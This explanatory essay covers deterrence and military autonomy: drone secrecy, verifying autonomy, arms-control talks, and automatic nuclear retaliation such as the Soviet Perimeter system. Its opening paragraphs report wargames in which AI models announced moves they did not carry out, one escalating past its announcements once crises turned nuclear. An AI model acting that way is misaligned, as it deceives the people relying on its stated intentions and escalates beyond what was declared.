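Payne's games provide some evidence against deliberate unpredictability. Google's Gemini 3 Flash described its unpredictability as a strategic tool, and its actions matched its announcements only half the time, compared with 72 to 75 per cent for the other two models. Opponents were more than twice as likely to rate its announcements as not credible. It won only four of its 12 games against other models, the fewest of the three.

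This evidence is weak. Gemini may have lost for other reasons, and some of the behaviour may have come from the briefing, which described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. The most successful model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, wasn't consistently honest either. It usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but often went further once the crisis turned nuclear. That helped it win games, but a government that wants to prevent a war has a different aim.

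A state can avoid much of this trade-off by being predictable about when its machines will attack but unpredictable about how they will fight. For example, its drones could choose at random among five routes that engineers have tested. Commanders would know that every route was acceptable, while a rival would have to defend against all five. The rule for opening fire would stay fixed and public, though the rival would still need reason to believe the state would follow it.

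Engineers could build this division into the software. An adaptive program would choose routes and tactics, and a separate, much simpler program would block the weapon unless certain conditions were met. The simpler program would be easier to test, but it would be only as reliable as the information it received. For example, a rule against firing at friendly aircraft requires the program to recognise them, which the Patriot's computer failed to do.

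## How much should a rival be able to see and check?

A government can publish the rule under which its drones open fire, but a rival can't see the program meant to enforce it. If the government let the rival's engineers read that program, they would learn whether the drones follow the rule, but also how to defeat them.

Threats have a similar problem. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine much like Kahn's but hasn't yet announced it when a rogue American general sends his bombers to attack. Dr. Strangelove complains that the whole point of such a machine "is lost if you keep it a secret". *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, by Brendan Green and Austin Long (2017), begins with this film and discusses capabilities that depend on secrecy. A rival won't fear such a capability if it doesn't know about it, but once it knows, it can start working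 on a defence.

### When states reveal what they have

The calculation from the first section shows both sides of the problem. Suppose a rival values a prize at 100 and holding back at 10, and expects a punishment worth −40 on average. It thinks an attack has a 60 per cent chance of success, but the defender has secretly bought drones that cut the real chance to 30 per cent.

| What the defender does | Chance of success, as the rival sees it | Value of attacking | Does the rival attack? |
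|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the drones secret | 60% | 20 | Yes |
| Reveals them, and the rival finds no countermeasure | 30% | −10 | No |
| Reveals them, and the rival finds a weak countermeasure | 45% | 5 | No |
| Reveals them, and the rival finds a strong countermeasure | 55% | 15 | Yes |

Secret drones help the defender win a war but do nothing to prevent one. If the rival can find a strong countermeasure, revealing the drones only delays the attack, and the defender then has to fight with drones that are less effective.

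Green and Long's later article, *Conceal or Reveal*, predicts that states are more likely to reveal a capability when it can be duplicated, so that they could do the same job another way if a rival defeated it, and when it is doubtful that the rival can respond with countermeasures. The article argues that states in long peacetime competitions sometimes have reason to reveal secret capabilities, which most earlier scholars had doubted. This makes sense, because a rivalry may last decades without a war, and a weapon kept secret throughout would not have influenced the rival.

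Revealing a capability can also make a rival waste money. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes governments releasing information so that competitors spend heavily on defences against something they only partly understand. War on the Rocks counts the unveiling of the American F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft among the successful uses of this approach against the Soviet Union. But a partly understood weapon can also frighten a rival. A rival that sees part of a new drone swarm might buy unnecessary air defences, or it might decide that the swarm threatens its nuclear missiles and prepare to launch them sooner.

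### Why software is risky to reveal

Much of the value of a more-autonomous force lies in its software. A rival that steals a targeting program may only have to adapt it before running it on its own drones, whereas it would still need a factory to build a fighter from stolen plans. The rival could also run the program through millions of simulated attacks to look for a paint pattern or manoeuvre that confuses every drone in the original owner's fleet.

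Green and Long's two conditions therefore lead to different conclusions about secrecy. A rival that has the program can probably find countermeasures, which is a reason to keep it secret. But engineers can replace software much faster than aircraft, so losing one version matters less, though only if the new version is really different. A neural network retrained on nearly the same pictures may keep the same blind spots.

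The owner can avoid part of this problem by revealing the hardware and what it can do while keeping the software secret. The number of drones is a good thing to reveal. A rival that learns of 5,000 drones along a coast may buy more interceptors, but knowing the number doesn't help it find or fool the drones.

### Secrecy around Replicator

The Pentagon tried something like this with Replicator, a programme it announced in August 2023. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) reports that the programme aimed to field several thousand cheap, expendable autonomous vehicles by 2026 to keep pace with China. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, wanted Chinese leaders who were considering aggression to conclude each morning that "today is not the day". They had to know about the programme for that to work. But Hicks also promised a force that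 would be "harder to plan for", and officials declined to give details, citing security.

Three months after the announcement, Bajak found the details vague and the funding uncertain. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon for deployment, an assessment its own directive required. The following May, the Pentagon named one of the chosen systems, the Switchblade 600 loitering munition, but kept others classified.

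Announcing the numbers while hiding most of the systems fits Green and Long's theory fairly well. But a secret programme can look much the same from outside whether it is succeeding or failing. Replicator had reportedly delivered hundreds of machines, not thousands, by its August 2025 deadline. A rival that learns of such a shortfall will discount the next announcement.

The silence about autonomy is harder to judge. If China had learned that a person must approve every strike, it would have known that jamming could stop the drones. Without that information, Chinese planners had to allow for the possibility that nobody could call the drones off, which weakens assurance.

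### Why autonomy is hard to verify

Even if both governments declared how autonomous their drones were, each would want to check the other's declaration. Arms inspectors have usually relied on physical measurements. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives the example of the SS-20 and SS-25, two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons, because the missiles carried different arrangements of warheads.

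Horowitz points out that nobody can directly observe a system's level of autonomy. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may have the same airframe, camera and computer. A rival could listen for the pilot's radio signals, but the owner could fake those signals or keep an autonomous drone under remote control until a war began.

Software updates make inspections go out of date quickly. Suppose a treaty allows each side 500 drones that need a person's approval to fire, and inspectors confirm on Monday that all 500 comply. That evening, technicians start installing fully autonomous software on ten drones at a time. If each batch takes 15 minutes, they finish in twelve and a half hours. Rebuilding 500 missiles would take far longer, and satellites might spot the work.

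Letting inspectors read the software would not be enough either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* finds that methods for working out what a neural network does are still too immature to produce evidence that all experts would accept. Inspectors could more easily check a small, conventional program that blocks the weapon until a person approves. They could read it line by line, but they would still need to know that nothing else on the drone could bypass it.

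### Coe and Vaynman's trade-off

Arms control monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. For example, an inspector who tours a country's military sites looking for banned weapons also learns which buildings an air force would want to bomb. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this trade-off has prevented agreements on many kinds of weapons. They find evidence of it in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War.

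Suppose a state gains 60 if it cheats on an agreement without being caught, and loses 40 if inspectors catch it. If they catch a cheat with probability *d*, cheating pays when

60(1 − *d*) > 40*d*, or *d* < 60%

Satellite photographs might catch 80 per cent of cheats on an agreement about tanks and reveal little that an enemy could use. If the agreement covered drone software, counting aircraft might catch 5 per cent, while reading the code might catch 70 per cent but could show the rival how to defeat the fleet. Both governments might prefer an agreement to an arms race, yet have no way to catch enough cheats at an acceptable risk.

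The same calculation suggests starting with promises that are less tempting to break. If cheating gains only 10, inspectors need to catch just over 20 per cent of cheats. A rule about how close patrol boats may come to each other's ships is probably one such promise, but a ban on autonomous attack in wartime almost certainly isn't.

### Checking without reading the code

Inspectors could use methods that reveal less than the full program. Each has a weakness that a determined cheat could exploit.

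| Method | What it can show | How the owner could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the drone in tests | It held fire without a person's approval in those tests | Install other software afterwards |
| Compare a digital fingerprint of the software | The program has not changed since the last check | Hide a second program on the drone |
| Keep a sealed record of every attack | A person approved a particular attack | Stage the approval |
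| Limit range or weapons | The drone can't reach or destroy certain targets from its base | Carry it closer, or fit a bigger warhead |

A digital fingerprint is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a program. In practice, any change to the program produces a different fingerprint, and nobody can reconstruct the program from it. Suppose the owner has secretly changed the software on 50 of its 500 drones. Inspectors who check the fingerprints of 20 drones chosen at random have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one altered drone, above the 60 per cent they need.

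A software fingerprint can show that two programs are the same, but not what either does. A drone could also report the old fingerprint while running new software, so both sides must trust the hardware that calculates it. Inspectors would also need a new fingerprint after every legitimate update, which could mean every week.

In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that a weapon's owner keep a sealed record of each attack, containing the video and the operator's commands, and give an outside body only the record's digital fingerprint. If someone later alleged that a drone had attacked without approval, the owner could open that one record, and the fingerprint would show whether anyone had edited it. Sealed records would be most useful after a peacetime incident, when a government with nothing to hide wants to prove what its operators did, but they can't stop a government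 from switching to full autonomy on the first day of a war.

None of these methods could assure a rival that people will keep control of a force throughout a war. They could support narrower promises, which governments can also make more believable by how they behave.

### What makes a display of force believable

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines how governments can signal their intentions about AI. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner describe two kinds of costly signal besides tied hands and sunk costs. Instalment costs continue for as long as a government keeps its commitment. Reducible costs come at the start, but the government can recover them later, depending on how it acts.

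A public demonstration is mainly a sunk cost. The owner pays for the drones, the range and the targets, and the rival sees the results without seeing the code. How much it proves depends on who controls the conditions. An interceptor that works half the time has a 1 in 32 chance of hitting five targets in a row. If a government films 30 of these five-target runs in private and releases the best one, it has about a 61 per cent chance of showing a perfect run. The same five hits are much stronger evidence if the government announces the date beforehand and invites foreign observers.

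The observers may also learn how the drones search, turn or divide up their targets. The owner can reduce this risk by using older tactics in the demonstration and keeping the newer ones for war. Such a demonstration works well for deterrence by denial, which only requires the rival to believe that the defence is good enough, but it does little for assurance, because the rival can't learn from a successful attack on a target ship when the drones would attack a real one.

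### Published rules and declared human control

Rules of use can give that information. According to Horowitz, sixty countries have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States initiated in 2023. Bajak reported in the declaration's first year that China, Russia, Iran, India and Pakistan had not signed it.

A published rule constrains a government if courts, voters, legislators or allies would punish it for breaking the rule. The same rule is therefore more believable from some governments than from others. Even a government with a free press may escape punishment if the only evidence of a violation is on a drone that crashed at sea. Outsiders can more easily check compliance with a rule about where drones may fly than with one about who approves their shots.

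Declaring that people will control every attack is weak evidence that they will, because a government can easily say so whatever it plans to do. Several nuclear powers have made such declarations about nuclear weapons, but those concern a small number of decisions at the top of government. For conventional drones, a government could make the promise more credible by building them so that they can't fire until they receive a fresh coded signal from an operator. A government that secretly planned to use the drones without supervision would not want to accept that limit, so the design is evidence that the promise is sincere.

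But jamming could then disarm the drones, so the design is better suited to peacetime patrols than to stopping an invasion. The owner could use different hardware for the two jobs and let foreign observers examine only the patrol drones, though the rival would still have to take the others into account.

Tools that record and explain a drone's decisions have reducible costs. They are expensive to build, but the owner recovers some of the money through better testing and fewer accidents. This makes them a weaker signal, because a government with aggressive plans also wants drones that work. The tools can still make a rival safer by helping to prevent mistaken attacks.

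### Marked defensive zones

A government could also promise that its armed drones will stay within announced boundaries. The rival can check this from outside with its own ships, radar and satellites. If it watches for 300 days and no drone leaves, the chance of one leaving on any given day is probably below about 1 per cent, by the same arithmetic as for the 300 perfect tests.

The owner gives up some military capability for as long as it keeps this promise, because drones that stay inside the zone can't scout or threaten anything beyond it. It can strengthen the promise by using machines that physically can't travel far, such as moored launchers. These are somewhat less flexible in war, but they still make an invasion harder.

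Drones that stay inside a marked zone in peacetime may not stay there in a war, when their owner has much more to gain by sending them out. A zone around an island that both sides claim would also look to the rival like an attempt to take possession of it, and the rival might send a ship in just to show that it doesn't accept the claim. Marked zones are therefore most useful in undisputed waters or along a settled border.

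### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

Rivals could agree on how their forces should behave when they meet in disputed waters. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, after years of collisions and harassment between their navies. The agreement required ships to stay well clear of each other and barred them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. The two navies also agreed to use standard signals and to meet every year to review what had gone wrong.

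Neither navy had to reduce its fleet or open its ships to inspection, because the agreement covered conduct that the other side could see. Horowitz judges that the agreement's notification procedures and information sharing reduced the risk of accidental conflict, "albeit mildly". Even that modest effect is encouraging for more-autonomous forces, because agreements that require inspecting them are so hard to reach.

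Horowitz's proposed agreement centres on sharing information, but it could also adapt some of the 1972 rules. For example, an uncrewed boat might have to stay 500 metres from crewed ships, avoid pointing targeting radar at them, and broadcast its identity. Engineers can program the minimum distance into the boat's software, and the other side's crew can measure whether the boat keeps to it. A machine won't break the rule out of bravado, as a human captain might, but nobody is aboard to answer the radio if something unexpected happens.

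Under the agreement, both sides would have to keep forgoing harassment that might sometimes be useful. Each could stop cooperating if the other broke the rules, so neither would need inspectors. However, a rival that knows for certain from the identifying signal that a boat is uncrewed may be more willing to sink it, so the agreement would need to treat attacks on uncrewed vessels as serious violations.

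Horowitz expects the agreement to work best in peacetime and warns that software failures are hard to explain convincingly. If a drone fires by mistake, its owner may have to disclose part of the program to prove that the shot was an accident. The rival could use that information to build countermeasures or to make its own drones more reliable and therefore more effective. Horowitz thinks the United States may be especially cautious about disclosing such information to China.

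The easiest information to share would make a rival's weapons safer without making them perform better, as information about code locks on nuclear weapons does. Horowitz says it "remains unclear from a technical perspective" how this could work for AI. For instance, a method that stops drones from mistaking fishing boats for warships also makes them better at finding warships. A government has to decide whether it is more afraid of its rival's drones working well or going wrong, and its answer may change when a crisis starts.

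### The 2026 talks in Geneva

Most governments want more than voluntary exchanges of information. They have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively harmful or indiscriminate. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement.

Support for negotiations looked strong before the treaty's review conference in November 2026. On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution calling for negotiations on "an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against it, and nine countries abstained. Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, had already proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the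 next two years to complete a draft protocol, which would be a binding addition to the treaty.

The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with a weaker result. Experts from the member states will spend 2027 and 2028 working to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and states will decide later whether it should be legally binding. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that at around two o'clock that morning, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had gone.

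Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for binding rules, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) puts support at around 100 countries and lists the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. Many more countries backed the resolution in the October vote because it did not specify that the instrument must be binding.

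Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Supporters of a treaty replied that those laws were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The Swiss president of the conference called the compromise a significant step forward, but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

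The debate in Geneva was mainly about protecting people in war, and a treaty that achieved this would not automatically make deterrence more stable. If a treaty required human control, rivals would know what to expect but would have trouble verifying compliance. Binding rules could still make a published policy more believable, because a government that broke them would face legal and diplomatic consequences as well as embarrassment at home.

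Some observers and former military officers told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a new process outside the convention. Supporters could then agree on a treaty without Russian or American consent, but it would bind only the countries that joined, so a state worried about Russian or American drones would still have to judge them by what it could see.

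## Can an automatic threat deter better than one a leader must carry out?

Governments promise human control of their weapons to reassure rivals, but a government that wants to frighten a rival may have reason to give up that control. If the rival doubts that any leader would carry out a threat, handing the decision to a machine might make the threat easier to believe.

Suppose a nuclear power threatens to answer an invasion of its ally with a nuclear strike, and the invader has nuclear weapons too. The argument for an automatic threat has four steps:

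1. Once the invasion has begun, carrying out the threat would be irrational, because the invader would retaliate and the ally's territory isn't worth the defender's own cities.
2. The invader knows this and expects the defender to back down.
3. A machine that can't relent would launch the strike anyway.
4. An invader who faces such a machine will therefore hold back.

The argument that an automatic threat can deter better grew out of Schelling's work on commitment, which showed that giving up a choice can be an advantage. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) explain it with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can't swerve, so the other driver has to. They also quote the political scientist Dan Reiter, who notes that a computer is "untroubled if an action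 is genocidal or suicidal".

Kahn's imaginary Doomsday Machine is an extreme case of this reasoning. Nobody could doubt the threat because nobody could stop the machine, which is also why Kahn rejected the idea.

### Does a threat need to be certain?

Schelling also described a "threat that leaves something to chance", which does not require a machine. A government can make such a threat by putting its nuclear forces on alert or letting lower commanders decide when to fire, which raises the risk that it will lose control of the crisis. A rival that is sure no leader would choose nuclear war may still fear that one will start unintentionally.

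A small chance of nuclear retaliation can be enough to deter an invasion. Suppose the invader values the territory at 100 and its losses from a nuclear strike at 10,000. It should expect to lose more than it gains if the chance of a strike is above about 1 per cent. A machine that raises the chance from 5 per cent to 100 per cent adds nothing to deterrence in this case, but it turns any invasion into a nuclear war. Relying on chance is also dangerous, because a government that creates a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war in each of ten crises has a nearly 10 per cent chance of at least one such war.

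Leaders may get more of this risk than they want. According to a War on the Rocks article that applies Schelling's ideas to AI, faster decisions, vulnerable networks and disinformation will add an element of chance to crises whether or not anyone intends it.

The claim that carrying out the threat would be irrational is also stronger in some cases than in others. Leaders whose own cities have been destroyed might well retaliate, even if they gained nothing by it. Rivals have more reason to doubt a threat made to defend an ally or to protect an aggressor's conquest. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research by Sechser and Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear threats work for anything beyond self-defence.

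### What the rival has to believe

A machine deters a rival only if the rival believes that the machine exists, that it is on, and that its owner can't or won't switch it off. A rival who puts the chances of these at 70, 70 and 50 per cent respectively sees about a 25 per cent chance that the machine will fire. That would be more than enough to deter the rival in the example above, but not one with much more to gain or less to lose.

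The hardest problem is whether to let leaders cancel the strike. If they can, the rival can again hope that they will back down, and the threat loses the advantage of being automatic. If they can't, they have no way to stop a strike triggered by a faulty sensor or by a pilot who strayed across the line by mistake.

Automation also works badly if both sides try it. If both drivers in a game of chicken throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, neither can swerve in response to the other's commitment. The same could happen if a defender automated its response to an invasion while the invader automated its response to any defence.

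A government would find it difficult to prove that it has an automatic launch system, because no government will hand its launch software to an enemy. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) adds that a government has good reason to bluff, since a bluff could bring the same advantage without the danger. The paper suggests that a rival would look at how desperate the government was, whether it distrusted its own officers, whether it had bluffed before, and what spies and intercepted messages revealed. The government could also test the system in public, which would show that it can fire but not that it has been left switched on.

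### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union came closest to building an automatic threat with Perimeter, which many writers call Dead Hand. It uses rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. If an attack has destroyed normal communications, the rockets fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Accounts differ on who or what decides to launch the rockets. The most alarming one comes from Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, based on interviews with Russians who designed and operated the system and with American officials. It describes this sequence:

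1. In a crisis, the General Staff sends a radio station near Moscow an activation message containing part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Equipment at the station watches for nuclear explosions nearby and for a break in communications with the General Staff.
3. If it detects both, it puts together a launch order and transmits it to rocket sites up to 600 miles away.
4. The rockets launch themselves and spend about half an hour sending the order to nuclear missiles, which then fire without their crews.

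In this account a small team at the station carries out some mechanical steps, and everything else is automatic.

Other accounts give people a larger role. *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) says that three officers deep in a bunker were to launch the rockets. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2006), by Pavel Podvig, says that Perimeter is only a communications system and has no automatic response. Podvig accepts that missiles could launch without their local crews, but he thinks Blair confused how an order travels with who gives it.

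A designer's testimony supports Podvig. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records a 1993 interview in which Viktor Surikov said that he and his subordinates had designed an automatic trigger with seismic, light and radiation sensors. His institute's director and a senior Communist Party official approved it. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev then rejected it on a general's advice, and the trigger "was never realized".

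A Soviet document from 1985 suggests that the Perimeter retaliatory system was not yet fully automatic. In it, Oleg Belyakov, the party official in charge of the arms industry, complained that nobody had paid enough attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system. Under the proposal, leaders would switch the system on in a crisis, "with a notification to the adversary". The Soviet Union had tested Perimeter's rockets in November 1984, and Belyakov probably would not have complained if Perimeter had already been fully automatic when he wrote.

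On balance, the evidence therefore suggests that the Soviet system kept a person in the decision. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, concludes that the fully automatic mode lacked support among Soviet leaders and that the command system never operated in it. It is not known how much freedom the officers at the reserve command post would have had.

Whoever made the final launch decision, Perimeter did little to deter by commitment, because Moscow kept it secret. American intelligence tracked the 1984 test, but according to Blair it looked unremarkable. The system probably mainly affected Soviet leaders. Blair told ABC News in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* that it gave them some confidence that their forces could still launch "even if they didn't make a fast decision". This benefit, which Schelling saw in survivable forces,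 doesn't require a machine that nobody can stop.

### Stanislav Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

On the night of 26 September 1983, a computer processing signals from Soviet early-warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States. A few minutes later it reported several more. The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong, but the satellite pictures showed no launch. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false.

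Petrov had several reasons to doubt the alarm. A surprise attack seemed unlikely, a real one would have involved far more than a handful of missiles, and the satellite system was new and unreliable. Soviet radars also hadn't detected anything, as War on the Rocks notes. A commission later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

Many writers credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig (Russian Nuclear Forces Project, 2022) objects that this assumes Soviet forces were ready to launch on warning, when they had prepared to absorb an attack and then retaliate. The alarm seems to have reached the General Staff automatically, before Petrov's assessment did, and Podvig found no sign that anyone there considered acting on it. He thinks that, at worst, the leadership would have issued a preliminary command, which makes it physically possible to transmit a launch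 order but doesn't launch anything, and commanders would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

If Podvig is right, a machine that launched on a satellite warning might have started a war that night, but one that waited for explosions and a loss of contact with Moscow, as Perimeter did, would have done nothing. Waiting is a strong safeguard, but it requires missiles that can survive the first strike. Russia's published doctrine has moved away from waiting. Since 2020 it has listed reliable data on a missile launch as possible grounds for using nuclear weapons, though Podvig cautions that Moscow may only want to keep attackers uncertain.

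### How a small daily risk adds up

Suppose an automatic nuclear system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing in error on any given day. The chance that it gets through 300 days without doing so is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74 per cent, which leaves about a 26 per cent chance of an accidental strike.

| Chance of firing in error each day | Over a 10-day crisis | Over 300 days | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
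| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 26% | 97% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.3% | 4% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.001% | 0.03% | 0.4% |

The owner can reduce the risk by switching the machine on only in a crisis, as Belyakov proposed. But a crisis is also when sensors pick up the most unusual activity and an enemy is most likely to interfere with them.

Requiring two signs of attack greatly reduces the risk of a false alarm if the signs fail independently. If explosion sensors give a false reading on one day in 1,000, and communications with the leadership fail on one day in 1,000, both happen on the same day only once in a million days. But conventional bombing or jamming might cut communications on one day in ten. The daily risk of a false alarm would then be 1 in 10,000, or about 3 per cent over 300 days.

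Podvig reports that Soviet designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Nobody can confirm a probability that low by testing. Showing that the daily risk is below 1 in a million would take about 3 million days, or more than 8,000 years, by the rule of thumb for trials without a failure.

People also offer some protection against flaws that can affect a whole fleet of machines. In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, and the others recognised the order as an error. But officers so willing to doubt an order might also hesitate over a real one.

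### Retaliation as a classification problem

Any rule for retaliating faces the always/never dilemma, a trade-off between missing a real attack and responding to a false alarm. In *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, Aambø (2026) treats this trade-off the way a doctor might treat the one in medical testing, where a test sensitive enough to catch every illness will also flag some healthy people as ill.

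The model imagines several states that own a deterrent together and vote on whether to use it. Let *R* be the chance that they retaliate after a real attack and *F* the chance that they do so when there was none. If a rival gains *B* from an attack that goes unpunished and loses *C* if the coalition retaliates, it attacks when

*R* < *B* / (*B* + *C*)

The table shows what happens as a hypothetical coalition of four requires more votes to retaliate. Each member votes to retaliate 85 per cent of the time after a real attack and 5 per cent of the time after a false alarm, the most favourable figures that Aambø considers.

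| Votes needed | Retaliates after a real attack | Retaliates after a false alarm | Rival attacks only if its gain exceeds the punishment by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 18.5% | About 2,000 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 1.4% | 82 |
| 3 | 89.0% | 0.05% | 8 |
| 4 | 52.2% | 0.0006% | 1.1 |

Aambø tried seven ways of weighting the members' votes in 14 situations, including some where judgement was much less reliable. Equal votes performed best, averaging 0.93 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Letting one member decide alone performed worst, averaging 0.72.

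Requiring two out of four votes to retaliate usually worked best. The paper calls this a majority, although it is only half. Excluding one situation in which members were almost guessing, retaliation under this rule followed 92 per cent of real attacks and 12 per cent of false alarms. A rival would attack only if its gain were more than about 11.5 times the punishment.

That is strong deterrence, but a 12 per cent error rate is worryingly high for nuclear weapons. Over five false alarms, the chance of at least one unprovoked strike would be 47 per cent. The two-vote rule scores highest because the scoring method subtracts *F* from *R*, which treats a percentage point of either error as equally bad, and few governments would agree with that. Since a nuclear strike would harm a rival far more than almost any conquest would benefit it, the table suggests that even a unanimity rule could deter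 while making false responses extremely rare.

The model is about votes, but the same arithmetic applies to a machine that combines four sensors. The model's main weakness, its assumption that each vote is independent, applies too. Aambø acknowledges that allies share intelligence and influence one another. Similarly, four satellites with the same software could all mistake sunlight for a missile.

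### Experiments on automated nuclear threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes people take a nuclear threat more seriously. Participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia had invaded Estonia. Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO's attack.

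| | British public, September 2023 | British public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39% either way |
| Did it make people more willing to back down? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Did it make an accidental launch seem more likely? | Yes, by more than 13 points | Yes | Not significantly |

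In the first study, 20 per cent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 11 per cent for the ordinary one. The second study dropped a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, which may explain its weaker result. Automation didn't significantly increase public support in the first study for military spending or for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons, so it had smaller drawbacks for Russia than the researchers had expected.

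The politicians' answers are the hardest to fit to the theory. They were more willing to back down from the machine, but they didn't think it more likely to fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate, or may have found it easier to justify retreating from something so unprecedented. Either way, automation didn't work by removing doubt, which is the mechanism proposed in the original argument. The politicians also put the chance of nuclear use at 39 per cent when Putin kept control, so they didn't dismiss his threat as irrational.

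The experiments probably overstate what a real government would gain. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on, which removed much of the doubt a real rival would have. Each politician also read both versions, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Between 42 and 47 per cent of the public in the first study still supported defying the threat.

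### Which states are likely to automate?

Horowitz argues that a secure second strike makes dangerous uses of AI less likely. If so, states that fear losing their leaders and launchers in the first hour of a war should be the most tempted to automate. Horowitz names North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, as countries that might be more tempted than the United States. Autocrats may have another motive, since a machine is useful to a leader who doesn't trust the army.

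This prediction comes from theory, and Horowitz calls it an empirical question that the coming years will help to answer. The Soviet record fits it only in part. Surikov, who designed the automatic trigger, told his interviewer that knowledgeable Soviet leaders didn't believe their forces could ride out an attack and respond effectively. So the fear Horowitz describes existed, at least in Surikov's circle, and it led to a design. But Akhromeyev rejected the design, which fits Horowitz's other point, that commanders dislike giving up control.

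If the prediction is right, drones that hunt for mobile launchers could also make a rival more likely to automate. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend that nuclear powers make their own second-strike forces more secure. That would remove the defensive reason for automating, but not the temptation to use automation for blackmail.

### Promises to keep people in control

Britain, France and the United States addressed human control of nuclear weapons in a joint paper for the 2022 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In its Nuclear Posture Review that year, the United States promised to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions about nuclear use. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. Russia had made no such pledge when Schwartz and Horowitz published their experiments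 in January 2026.

Schwartz and Horowitz propose turning these promises into a binding agreement that countries also write into their own laws. They admit that verifying it might be impossible. However, a government that wants to frighten a rival with an automatic arsenal has to announce it, and the announcement would break the agreement. Secret automation would be much harder to detect, but a government couldn't use it for blackmail without revealing it.

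A pledge of human control also does little to ensure that the control is good. By Podvig's account, Perimeter would have satisfied such a pledge, even though the decision might have been made by an officer in a bunker with no contact with the government. Petrov could overrule his computer because he had other evidence and good reason to distrust it. A successor with a more reliable system might trust it as readily as the Patriot operators trusted theirs.

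### Do conventional forces need automatic threats?

The argument for automatic threats assumes that rivals doubt a leader would carry them out, which is mostly untrue of conventional defence. Shooting down an incoming missile is plainly in a ship's interest, so no rival doubts that the crew would do it. Navies automate missile defence for speed, and when players in the RAND war game switched theirs to full autonomy as a signal, they added little to a threat that was already believable.

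The answer is less clear for conventional punishment. Suppose a rival values a prize at 100 and would lose 150 in a retaliatory drone strike. By Aambø's formula, the chance of retaliation has to reach 40 per cent to deter the rival, compared with about 1 per cent in the nuclear example. Doubts about the defender's will therefore matter more, and automation could remove some of them. But leaders are also more willing to carry out a threat that won't destroy their own country, so there should be less doubt to remove.

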